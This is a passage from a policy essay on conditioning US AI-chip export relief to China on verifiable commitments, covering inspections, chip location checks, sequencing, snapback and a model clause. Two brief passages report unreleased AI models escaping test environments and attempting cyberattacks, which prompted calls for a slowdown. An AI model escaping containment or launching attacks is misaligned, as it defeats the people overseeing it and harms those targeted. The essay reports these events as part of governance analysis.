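A condition on the state has the opposite weakness, because one careless company could make every other company lose its chips. The two kinds of condition can work together if a buyer's conduct decides whether it gets a licence and the government's conduct decides whether buyers still need one.

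### What can a check establish?

Governments could check compliance in four main ways, but none alone would reveal both where the chips are and what they are being used for.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Whether declared chips are at a declared site | Undeclared sites, and remote users | Decades of use for weapons and export controls, but no treaty applies it to AI data centres |
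| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Chips that left before registration, and false entries | Simple technology, but no international registry |
| Location check | That a chip is within some distance of a known place | What the chip is doing | Technically feasible, but little tested against a government trying to cheat |
| Data-centre monitoring | A site's size and power use, and perhaps the kind of work it does | Small sites, and the purpose of the work | Satellite monitoring works now, while checks on the computing itself are mostly research |

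Inspections and a registry work much better together, because inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose Alibaba receives the 75,000 chips that BIS approved for it and then passes 750 of them, or 1 percent, to someone else. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random from the registry and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of catching the diversion. If only 75 chips are missing, that chance falls to 26 percent.

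That would be good enough to stop a company from equipping a rival's large data centre, but not to stop a weapons laboratory that needed only a few dozen chips. The inspector also has to confirm that each chip is genuine, since a serial number on a metal case is easy to copy.

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted computer sends the chip a question that only this chip can answer, because it holds a secret key, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 400 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

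A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Someone who extracted the key could also answer from a different machine. The check shows only where the chip is, so officials could use it to catch smuggling out of Malaysia but not a military user in Beijing who rents the chip remotely. Chinese regulators have treated proposals for location tracking as a possible backdoor, so they might refuse the check on chips inside China.

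Large data centres are hard to hide. An H200 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, so 75,000 of them need about 105 megawatts. The power lines and cooling equipment for a site that size show up in satellite images. Two thousand H200s need under 3 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building could supply.

Finding out what the chips are computing is harder. In one proposed method, the operator saves copies of an AI model at intervals during training, and an inspector later repeats a short stretch of the training to see whether the result matches the saved copy. This could confirm that a declared training run took place as described. But the operator would have to reveal valuable secrets or find a way to run the test without revealing them, and engineers have not yet shown that such a system would withstand a determined government.

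### Six possible demands

Here is how six demands do on the four tests, from the narrowest to the broadest:

| Demand on China | Can China meet it? | Can outsiders observe it? | Would it cost less than the relief? | Which reason for the controls would it remove? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for end-use checks | Yes | Yes | Probably, even for modest relief | Doubt about where a buyer's chips are |
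| Action against diversion | Yes, for chips sold under licence | Mostly | Probably | Doubt about resale and smuggling |
| No chips for military users | Perhaps | Hardly | Doubtful | The main reason BIS gave in 2022 |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Part of the worry about faster military decisions |
| Sharing of serious AI incidents | Yes | Partly | Yes | None of those BIS gave in 2022 |
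| Limits on the pace of frontier AI | Yes, if the United States accepts them too | Mostly, for large training runs | Only if the limits suit China and relief is large | Fear that China will race ahead |

China showed in the exchange over the Unverified List that it will admit American officials for a limited reward. AI chips suit these visits better than most goods because they are used in large groups. At the earlier pace of 130 visits a year, inspectors could visit each of the roughly ten approved H200 buyers about once a month, though a buyer with several data centres would need more visits.

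Asking China to act against diversion is more delicate, because smuggling Nvidia's best chips into China breaks American law, and Beijing would find it humiliating to arrest people for breaking a foreign rule it condemns. It could more easily ensure that chips its companies buy legally stay at the locations named in the licence. It already decides which H200s may leave Hong Kong for the mainland, so it has the means to do this. The condition should be based on results, such as the share of registered chips that inspectors can find, because a government can stage a few arrests while most of the smuggling continues.

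Neither demand would address the main worry of 2022, that the Chinese military would use the chips. A condition that dealt with this directly would do best on the last test, but compliance would be the hardest to observe. Useful weapons simulations may need only a few thousand chips, too few for satellites to detect, and the buildings where they run are among the last places Beijing would open to inspectors.

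Checking where chips are would not show whether the military is using AI models trained on them. Even if monthly inspections confirmed that ByteDance still had all its chips, the company could train a model on them and give a copy to the army, which could run it on Huawei's hardware. A promise to keep chips from military users would therefore need a second promise about models, which would be harder to check because copies of a model are far easier to move and hide than chips.

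### What did the two governments agree in 2026?

American and Chinese diplomacy already covers human involvement and incident sharing. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) calls this a "modest accord" but treats it as a starting point. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by the American weapons laboratory Sandia, proposed building on it with official talks about military AI in general.

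Trump and Xi discussed safeguards for AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). At their Washington summit in September, they set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

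The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The American side had proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security. The two governments could reasonably disagree about whether such incidents include, for example, a model escaping its test environment without doing damage.

Washington was more reluctant in public than Beijing. Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Jeffrey Prescott of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that the summit might come to look like a fatal blunder because the leaders had chosen ceremony over action (*Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*,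 2026).

On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, after the summit in Shenzhen, he announced the agreement on military decisions. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

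The Chinese account of the meeting is vaguer. According to the official report in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. The report does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work in practice. The two governments' accounts of the 1991 missile pledge differed in much the same way.

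*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists September outcomes on tariffs, coal and rare earths, but none on chips. The Chinese account of November doesn't mention chips either. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the pledge on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence. So the United States got both commitments without offering chips, and it tightened the controls in the same week as the second commitment.

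This weakens the case for making either commitment a condition for relief. China has already accepted both in principle, so the United States would be easing controls in exchange for something it already has. It could still offer relief for more specific versions, such as an agreed definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, and written rules on which military actions need a human decision.

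Even the better versions would be hard to check. An officer who takes two seconds or less to approve each target a computer suggests, and approves them all, is only barely involved in the decision. A government could also show inspectors a weapon that waits for approval and change its software the next day. The United States can't see which incidents China leaves out of its reports, so a year without reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that China told no one. Some outside evidence would help, since engineers talk and a serious cyberattack leaves traces on other people's computers.

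### Trading relief for a slower pace

The broadest demand on the list is that China limit how fast it develops frontier AI. It became a more practical subject in September 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown after unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will reject any deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it "permanently in second place". They therefore propose that the United States seek a deal that binds both countries, and be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China into it.

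In an earlier essay, Goldstein and Salib argued that a country that fell behind in AI could face annihilation in a war with a rival whose AI had given it unassailable military dominance. A Chinese leader who believed this would not accept a permanent disadvantage in exchange for better trade. At the time, they recommended that both governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory.

Chip controls are an obvious way to throttle Chinese AI development, because they already slow Chinese AI companies. For the threat of throttling to pressure China into a mutual slowdown, the throttling would have to end once China accepted the deal. The two sides would need to settle whether signing is enough, which would let China sign without slowing down, or whether inspectors must first confirm that it has slowed down. If confirmation is required, the United States must accept the same inspections,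 since China would have as much reason to suspect cheating.

China's objection that a deal would leave it permanently second applies to equal limits on growth, but not to a common ceiling. Suppose the United States has seven times China's computing power, as Dan Wang estimates. If both agree to limit growth to 50 percent a year, and both grow at that rate, the gap stays at seven to one for as long as the deal lasts. If they instead agree on a ceiling at today's American level, and China grows by 60 percent a year, it reaches the ceiling in a little over four years.

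A limit on electricity would fall between the two. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on an investor's blog, suggests that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of new data centres they build, because self-improving AI would need huge additions of capacity. Inspectors could check such a cap fairly easily. But if Chinese chips did half as much arithmetic per watt as American ones, China would get half the computing power from the same cap. Access to American chips would close that gap, so easing export controls could help make an equal cap acceptable to Beijing, as well as being a reward for agreeing to it.

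Large training runs are easier to check than military use. Suppose a treaty required inspection of any run above 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice:

| Chips in a hidden data centre | Approximate power | Time to complete the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 290 days |
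| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years |

A cheating government would have to build a site that satellites can see or wait a long time for its model, unless it linked several small sites, used faster chips or found an algorithm that needs less computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines limits on training with chip tracking, checks on chip use and bans on some kinds of research. The paper says the agreement would be technically sufficient today, but concedes that better development methods could weaken it and that governments lack the political will.

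The most serious obstacle to Goldstein and Salib's proposal seems to be that Washington lacks the will to offer China a mutual deal. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead. If the United States insists on staying ahead, it is asking for a deal that, by Goldstein and Salib's argument, China will refuse. Goldstein and Salib could reply that a government becomes more willing to slow down once it knows its rival will too, which is plausible, but neither president has tested it.

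Another objection is that the United States has already carried out much of this threat, and China has responded by building its own chips. A new threat would have to target what the United States can still restrict, such as rented computing power and chip-making tools. An offer to lift the existing controls may now be more effective than a threat to keep them, provided Beijing believes the offer.

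Chinese officials may also distrust the Cold War precedent. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation in which the columnist reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the two superpowers took more than ten years after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to start managing their nuclear rivalry together. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviet side. This is one remark by one unnamed person, but a Chinese leader who shares the view would see a pace agreement as a step towards defeat, and more pressure would only confirm that suspicion.

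AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States start without threats, by regulating its own laboratories first and then trying to extend the limits abroad. The post argues that American limits would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. That would lessen the usual worry, that China would catch up in the meantime, but the effect would shrink as Chinese laboratories come to depend more on their own research.

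The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that an agreement on the pace of AI development needs mutual self-interest rather than trust. On that view, China would slow down because it also fears losing control of its AI systems. The chip controls would then matter less as a punishment than as a reason for Beijing to suspect that the United States was using a safety agreement to keep it behind. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw room for cooperation on its most dangerous risks. For chips, the nearest equivalent would be to grant a limited number of licences in return for a registry and regular inspections. Both governments could try this before either had to slow its AI development.

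## How could relief be arranged so that both sides believe in it?

Even a small exchange of licences for inspections would require some trust. China would wonder whether the licences would arrive and last, while the United States would wonder whether China would take the chips and then turn the inspectors away. Negotiators can ease these doubts in several ways, but many of them reassure one side by exposing the other to more risk. How well they work for chips depends on what the United States could still take back if the deal broke down.

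### Selling, rationing or renting

The United States cannot recall delivered chips, but it can still stop the future supply. Suppose it agrees to provide 150,000 chips over three years, and the deal collapses after the first:

| Arrangement | Chips China still has | Chips the US can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of all 150,000 at the start | 150,000 | None |
| Quota of 50,000 a year | 50,000 | 100,000 |
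| Rental of 150,000 in data centres outside China | None | 150,000 |

An immediate sale of chips is the easiest form of relief for Beijing to trust, because the United States has nothing left to deliver. But it also leaves Washington with no way to enforce what China promised in return. Renting out computing power shifts the risk to the Chinese company, because the operator can close its account in minutes, perhaps in the middle of a training run and with the company's data on a foreign server. Even rental isn't fully reversible, though, because the company keeps any finished model it has downloaded.

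A yearly quota spreads the risk over time, but the threat to stop it weakens as China's stock of chips grows. With a quota of 50,000 chips a year, the second year's shipment would double what China had received, while the fifth year's would add only a quarter, unless the newer chips were much faster.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests export limits that keep the American lead in computing power at a fixed ratio. It would tie the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, and stresses that quantity matters just as much. Many of the largest AI supercomputers still use H200s, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million of them. Both governments could calculate a fixed ratio. But China's quota would shrink whenever Huawei made more chips, so Beijing would probably see the rule as a limit on its own industry.

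Engineers might be able to make a sold chip more like a rented one by designing it to stop working unless the seller regularly renews a digital licence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using built-in chip features to check that buyers in risky countries keep to agreed uses. But Chinese regulators suspected the H20 of containing just such a remote off switch. Chinese engineers would also have physical access to the chip and plenty of time to disable the switch.

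### Small reciprocal steps

Suppose full compliance would cost China 60 and full relief is worth 100. If China complies first and the United States then breaks its promise, China loses 60. The two governments can instead divide the deal into four equal steps, each costing China 15 and bringing it 25:

| Step | China's total after its concession | China's total after American relief |
|---|---|---|
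| 1 | −15 | +10 |
| 2 | −5 | +20 |
| 3 | +5 | +30 |
| 4 | +15 | +40 |

China can now lose at most 15 if the United States breaks its promise. From the third step on, China would be ahead even if the United States stopped delivering relief.

Steps also let China test American sincerity with less at risk. Suppose Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to honour the whole deal or deliver nothing. The single exchange gives China an expected result of 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = −10, so it refuses. With four steps, China can stop after the first broken promise, which raises the expected result to 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 15 = +12.5. The steps lower the confidence China needs to begin from 60 percent to about 27 percent.

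The figures in the table are based on China keeping the relief it has already received, as it would with delivered chips. If the relief is rented computing power, the United States can wait for the fourth concession and then cut off all access, so China could still lose most of the 60. Dividing the exchange into steps protects China from this only if China can also withdraw its own concessions.

Some concessions, such as showing inspectors a secret laboratory, can't be divided into steps. Steps also take time. If the value of the relief halves every three years, as in the earlier H200 example, four steps a year apart would bring China about 25, 20, 16 and 12.5. The last is worth less than the 15 China would give up in return, so China would stop after three. Quarterly steps would largely avoid this.

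### Why a known last step invites cheating

Once China has made its fourth and last concession, the United States has received everything the deal would bring it. Suppose the United States loses 10 from each round of relief and gains 15 from each concession. If it withholds the last round, it avoids a loss of 10 and gives up nothing. Beijing can foresee this and refuse the fourth concession. The third step then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so China may refuse even the first concession.

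China has a similar temptation if it is supposed to keep admitting inspectors after the last chips arrive.

An open-ended arrangement changes the calculation because each side always has possible future rounds to lose. If there is an 80 percent chance after each round that another will follow, the United States can expect four more rounds on average (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Each is worth 15 − 10 = 5, so cheating would save 10 and lose 20. If the chance is only 60 percent, it can expect 1.5 more rounds, so cheating would still save 10 but lose only 7.5. The chance has to be above two-thirds for cheating to lose more than it saves.

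Unravelling is not certain, because a government may honour a last step to protect its reputation in other negotiations. But the risk is a reason to prefer concessions that China makes repeatedly, such as quarterly inspections, over those it makes once. For the same reason, promises may weaken towards the end of a presidency, when a president has few rounds left.

### Expiry dates and votes to renew

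An expiry date on a control helps with Beijing's fear that cautious officials will leave it in place forever. Relief that expires reassures Washington, because the control returns unless somebody renews the relief.

The 2025 truce used the second kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026 in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). Baker McKenzie warned clients in *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* that BIS had not repealed the rule and that the suspension depended on the wider deal with China remaining in good standing. If nobody extended the suspension, the licence requirements would "snap back into place", in the words of Paul, Weiss' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule*.

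China's suspension was due to end a day later. According to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025), it covered a Chinese restriction on affiliates of listed organisations that was similar in effect to the American one. Each side therefore faced the return of a comparable restriction at almost the same time. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported that BIS then extended its suspension by only two months. Short extensions keep both sides careful, but they don't give companies enough certainty to plan data centres.

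Governments have argued for decades over expiry dates for UN sanctions. The International Peace Institute found that the Security Council most often limits its sanctions to twelve months at a time, though sanctions over terrorism and weapons proliferation have tended to be indefinite. American and British officials worried that targets would expect to get away with doing much less if sanctions had a time limit. China, France and Russia replied that the Council could always extend the sanctions if the target failed to comply.

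That reply assumes there will be enough votes to renew the sanctions. Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* warned that the arms embargoes on Libya and South Sudan, both due to expire in May 2025, might lapse because Security Council members were divided. If a sanction lapses for this reason, the target gets relief without having done anything to earn it.

In the model used earlier, a simple expiry date can raise p, the chance of lasting relief if the target complies, and q, the chance if it doesn't, by the same amount. Suppose p is 0.3 and q is 0.2, and an expiry date adds 0.2 to both. The gap is still 0.1, so if relief is worth 100, complying raises the target's expected benefit from relief by only 10. The target loses 20 by complying, so it still resists.

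Renewal should therefore depend on compliance. If China has met the condition, the control could end unless Congress votes to keep it, and if China hasn't, the control could continue without a vote. Then p might rise to 0.5 while q stayed at 0.2, and the expected gain from complying would be 30, more than the cost.

### Scheduled reviews

A review makes officials look at a control again, so a target that has complied can expect them to notice, but it doesn't require them to act. Some Security Council resolutions contain only a commitment to review, which leaves the sanctions in force until a committee recommends a change.

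Reviewing sanctions may do little to end them. The sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on Liberia in 2003 supported a peace agreement, and most observers thought they had worked, but the Council renewed them for another year in December 2013. By then, according to the International Peace Institute, it was using them for nation-building, a task with no obvious end.

Hedman's results on American sanctions give no reason to expect much from reviews alone. Reviews would do more if officials had to publish a finding on each stated condition by a fixed date. Reviews could also reward partial compliance. A Security Council working group considered recommending such rewards in 2002, along with clear conditions for lifting sanctions, but its members could not agree on how long sanctions should last and how they should end.

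Reviews are better suited to technical thresholds, which officials can adjust without judging China's conduct.

### Snapback

A country may be more willing to relax a restriction if it knows it can quickly restore it. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) divides a mechanism for restoring restrictions into three parts: who can trigger it, what they must show, and how long it takes. In the Iran agreement, a participating country only had to believe there was "significant non-performance", and a dispute procedure of up to 35 days normally came before the 30-day wait for sanctions to return.

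The same timetable would be too slow for chips. At 50,000 chips a year, China would receive about 8,900 in 65 days, and its buyers would try to bring in more. Galbraith describes a similar danger with military force, where countries that know their authorisation will end in 60 days may fight harder while it lasts. A chip agreement should therefore pause shipments as soon as one side complains.

Galbraith points out that a party able to trigger a snapback gains influence even without using it, because the other parties try to keep it satisfied. If the United States could stop shipments merely by stating that it believed China had broken the agreement, Beijing would expect new demands. Requiring an independent finding within a few weeks would reduce this risk. The agreement could also discourage false alarms by raising the next quota if a complaint proved unfounded.

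Governments can dispute the trigger for restoring restrictions. A statement circulated at the United Nations (2025) argued that the agreed procedure had to be exhausted before sanctions on Iran could be restored, and that the American withdrawal from the nuclear agreement in 2018 was itself a material breach. Galbraith thought the low threshold for restoring sanctions was worthwhile in that agreement but generally preferred higher ones.

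### A neutral certifier

Washington might say that Beijing hasn't complied when it has. A certifier that both governments accept can reduce this risk, especially if relief follows automatically from its report. The Security Council has tied sanctions relief to a report several times. In 1995 it decided that certain sanctions on the former Yugoslavia would end a fixed time after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed their peace agreement.

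Some conditions, such as three governments signing a document, are easy for anyone to check. Deciding whether the Chinese military benefits from a commercial data centre takes much more judgement, so each government would care a great deal about who certified it. Governments can more easily agree on a certifier for a narrow question, such as whether inspectors found the chips they asked to see.

No international body does this work for chips today. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international AI agency and an agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Countries the agency found compliant could buy large numbers of the best chips, and members would withhold those chips from other countries. The United States would have to let outsiders decide whether Nvidia could sell to America's main rival, and it seems unlikely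 to agree to that soon.

A certifier also needs evidence to examine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on somebody being able to check how buyers use chips after a sale, but provide no means of doing so. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think governments could introduce some checks on the location, users and uses of chips in about a year. Even then, a certifier can only establish the facts. Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement even though inspectors had reported that Iran was within its limits.

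### Authority from Congress in advance

If Congress has to approve relief after China complies, Beijing has to guess how a future Congress will vote. A law could instead direct BIS to issue the licences once the certifier reports compliance. That would avoid the kind of delay Russia faced when it met the condition of the Jackson–Vanik amendment and then waited 18 years for Congress to repeal it.

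Members of Congress may be more willing to give away this power if they can take it back. The Lend-Lease Act of 1941 let President Roosevelt supply arms to other countries, but Congress could end that authority by passing a resolution in both chambers, which the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled such provisions unconstitutional in 1983. Congress can still reserve the right to block relief by ordinary law, but as with arms sales, it would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

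The higher bar helps Beijing believe the promise, although it may make Congress less willing to pass the law. A later Congress could still repeal it. The law would also have to limit BIS's power to replace the control with a new one.

### Coordination with allies

Beijing will value American relief less if another government's controls still restrict the same goods. This matters a lot for chip-making tools, which the Netherlands and Japan also control, but little for finished Nvidia chips.

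Allies can also undermine an offer by easing too early, because China would then get the goods without meeting the condition. The allies would need to agree on a common test and act within, say, 60 days of the certificate. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) looks for lessons in CoCom, the Cold War arrangement for joint controls. CoCom worked by consensus, so one member could block an exception all the others wanted.

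*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers shared controls under which exports would need a licence from an international authority. It warns that such agreements are hard to protect against a member that later decides to leave. The United States could avoid most of this problem by limiting its first offer to finished chips or rented ones and leaving chipmaking tools for later.

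### Controls that depend on the chip's security features

The conditions for loosening a control can also apply to the chip itself. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, published by the policy project Rebuilding, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposes restricting chips less if they have built-in features against smuggling and misuse. Burga designed the proposal for an exemption that let a company in a partly restricted country import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. A smuggler could set up a new company for a few thousand dollars and use its allowance.

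Burga would cut the limit to 200 chips in countries with a high risk of diversion, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. The draft rule would let BIS certify a model of chip in two ways:

- From 60 days after publication, a chip could qualify if BIS and the exporter can regularly check that it has not moved to a forbidden place.
- From ten months after publication, a chip could also qualify if it becomes much less useful for forbidden purposes, for instance because its connections to other chips slow down.

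In both cases, removing the feature would have to be difficult and expensive. Exporters would have to report any successful tampering, and BIS could withdraw the certificate.

The proposal gives Nvidia a reason to develop safer chips, because it could sell more of them. Burga cites a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from some export rules if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The large American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard. Burga's draft may need rewriting, since BIS has removed several licence exceptions, as Morrison Foerster explain, but the principle doesn't depend on any one exception.

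Burga excludes China and Russia because a determined government that has the chips might defeat any such security feature. Failure would also have different consequences in China's case. Burga's plan only tightens limits on ordinary chips, so if the security features failed, countries such as Malaysia could import no more than before. The certificate would permit sales to China that the controls now restrict, and a failure would put those chips beyond American control.

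Part of this objection does not apply if the chips stay outside China, because a Chinese company that rents them in Singapore cannot take them apart. Burga's exclusion is therefore a better argument against selling secured chips to China than against renting them to Chinese companies.

### A model clause

The November 2026 restriction on rented computing power is a promising place to try a conditional control. It is too new for many companies to depend on it, and the United States could withdraw the relief. In the draft below, China would be allowed to rent computing power in return for admitting inspectors to data centres that hold chips BIS has licensed for China. The amounts are illustrative.

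> (1) This section covers the licence requirement for data centres outside China that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. It permits no sale of chips to China, and no service to the armed forces, the police or any organisation on the Entity List. (2) China meets the condition in a quarter if, within 30 days of each request, it admits inspectors to data centres holding chips that BIS has licensed for China, and the inspectors account for every chip in a random sample of 300. (3) Within 15 days of the end of each quarter, a panel of three decides by majority whether China has met the condition, and considers nothing else. Each government appoints one member, and these two choose the third. If they cannot agree within 30 days, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration chooses. (4) Within 15 days of each of the panel's first four certificates of compliance, BIS licenses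 rentals of a further 360 million in total processing performance. The total then stays at 1.44 billion while China meets the condition. BIS may refuse a renter because of its conduct, but must offer the same amount to others. (5) If China fails the condition, no new rental begins, and current rentals end after 90 days unless the panel certifies compliance first. (6) Operators give BIS a list of their Chinese users every quarter. (7) BIS reviews the total every year and publishes its reasons. An increase takes effect at once, and a cut after a year. (8) This section lasts two years, and renews for another two each time China has met the condition in at least six of the eight quarters. (9) The president may suspend this section for other reasons after publishing them. Current rentals then continue for 180 days, except in an armed conflict between the two countries.

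Each of the four steps equals about 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. All four together equal roughly 91,000 H100s, or less than half a percent of the world's computing power in May 2026. The clause's sixth paragraph borrows from the January 2026 Federal Register rule on the H200, which requires applicants to list remote users in China. BIS could probably issue most of the clause itself, but Congress would have to pass the fourth and ninth paragraphs as law for them to bind a later administration.

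### Does the clause survive the objections?

China can't gain more under the clause by behaving worse first, because it would receive computing power for continuing to admit inspectors, not for ending an offence. This partly answers critics who say that conditional relief rewards bad conduct, though an honest buyer might be expected to admit inspectors without a reward. The clause also requires more of Beijing than the H200 policy did.

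The clause is less effective against smuggling, because inspectors would check only licensed chips. Chinese companies could pass every inspection while using smuggled chips elsewhere, so the United States would still have to pursue smugglers separately.

The worry that time limits and partial relief set a low bar applies here too. China could meet the condition even if a company trained a model on rented chips and gave the army a copy. The full rented capacity could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. If even one such model would be dangerous in Chinese hands, the capacity should be smaller or the condition stronger, for example by requiring monitoring of large training runs. Operators outside China could provide this monitoring more easily than those inside it.

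American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* would reject the whole approach. It calls for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips to China because military-civil fusion makes the distinction between civilian and military uses "effectively meaningless". The same argument would rule out most rentals. The clause can limit the damage if the argument is right, but can't prove it wrong. The argument seems too strong, since the army can't use computing power while ByteDance is using it for its own products. A reader who accepts the argument should still prefer denial without conditions.

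The clause deliberately limits what a president can do, because Beijing would put little trust in a promise that a president could drop overnight. Under the ninth paragraph, a president who wanted to punish China over Taiwan could still suspend the rentals, but would have to say why and, short of war, wait 180 days for current ones to end. If China broke the condition, they would end in 90 days. China would therefore get better treatment if it complied than if it didn't, although a president willing to accept some embarrassment could still abandon the deal.

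Beijing may object more than Washington. Chinese companies would depend on foreign servers that the United States could cut off, and Beijing has already kept out hundreds of thousands of H200s that China would have owned. Some Chinese officials would also notice that Washington had restricted the rentals in November and was now asking for something in return for allowing them again.

But China would risk little in the first step. Inspectors would visit commercial data centres and count chips that BIS had already licensed. If the first rental licences did not follow within 15 days of the certificate, China's commerce ministry could turn the next inspectors away.
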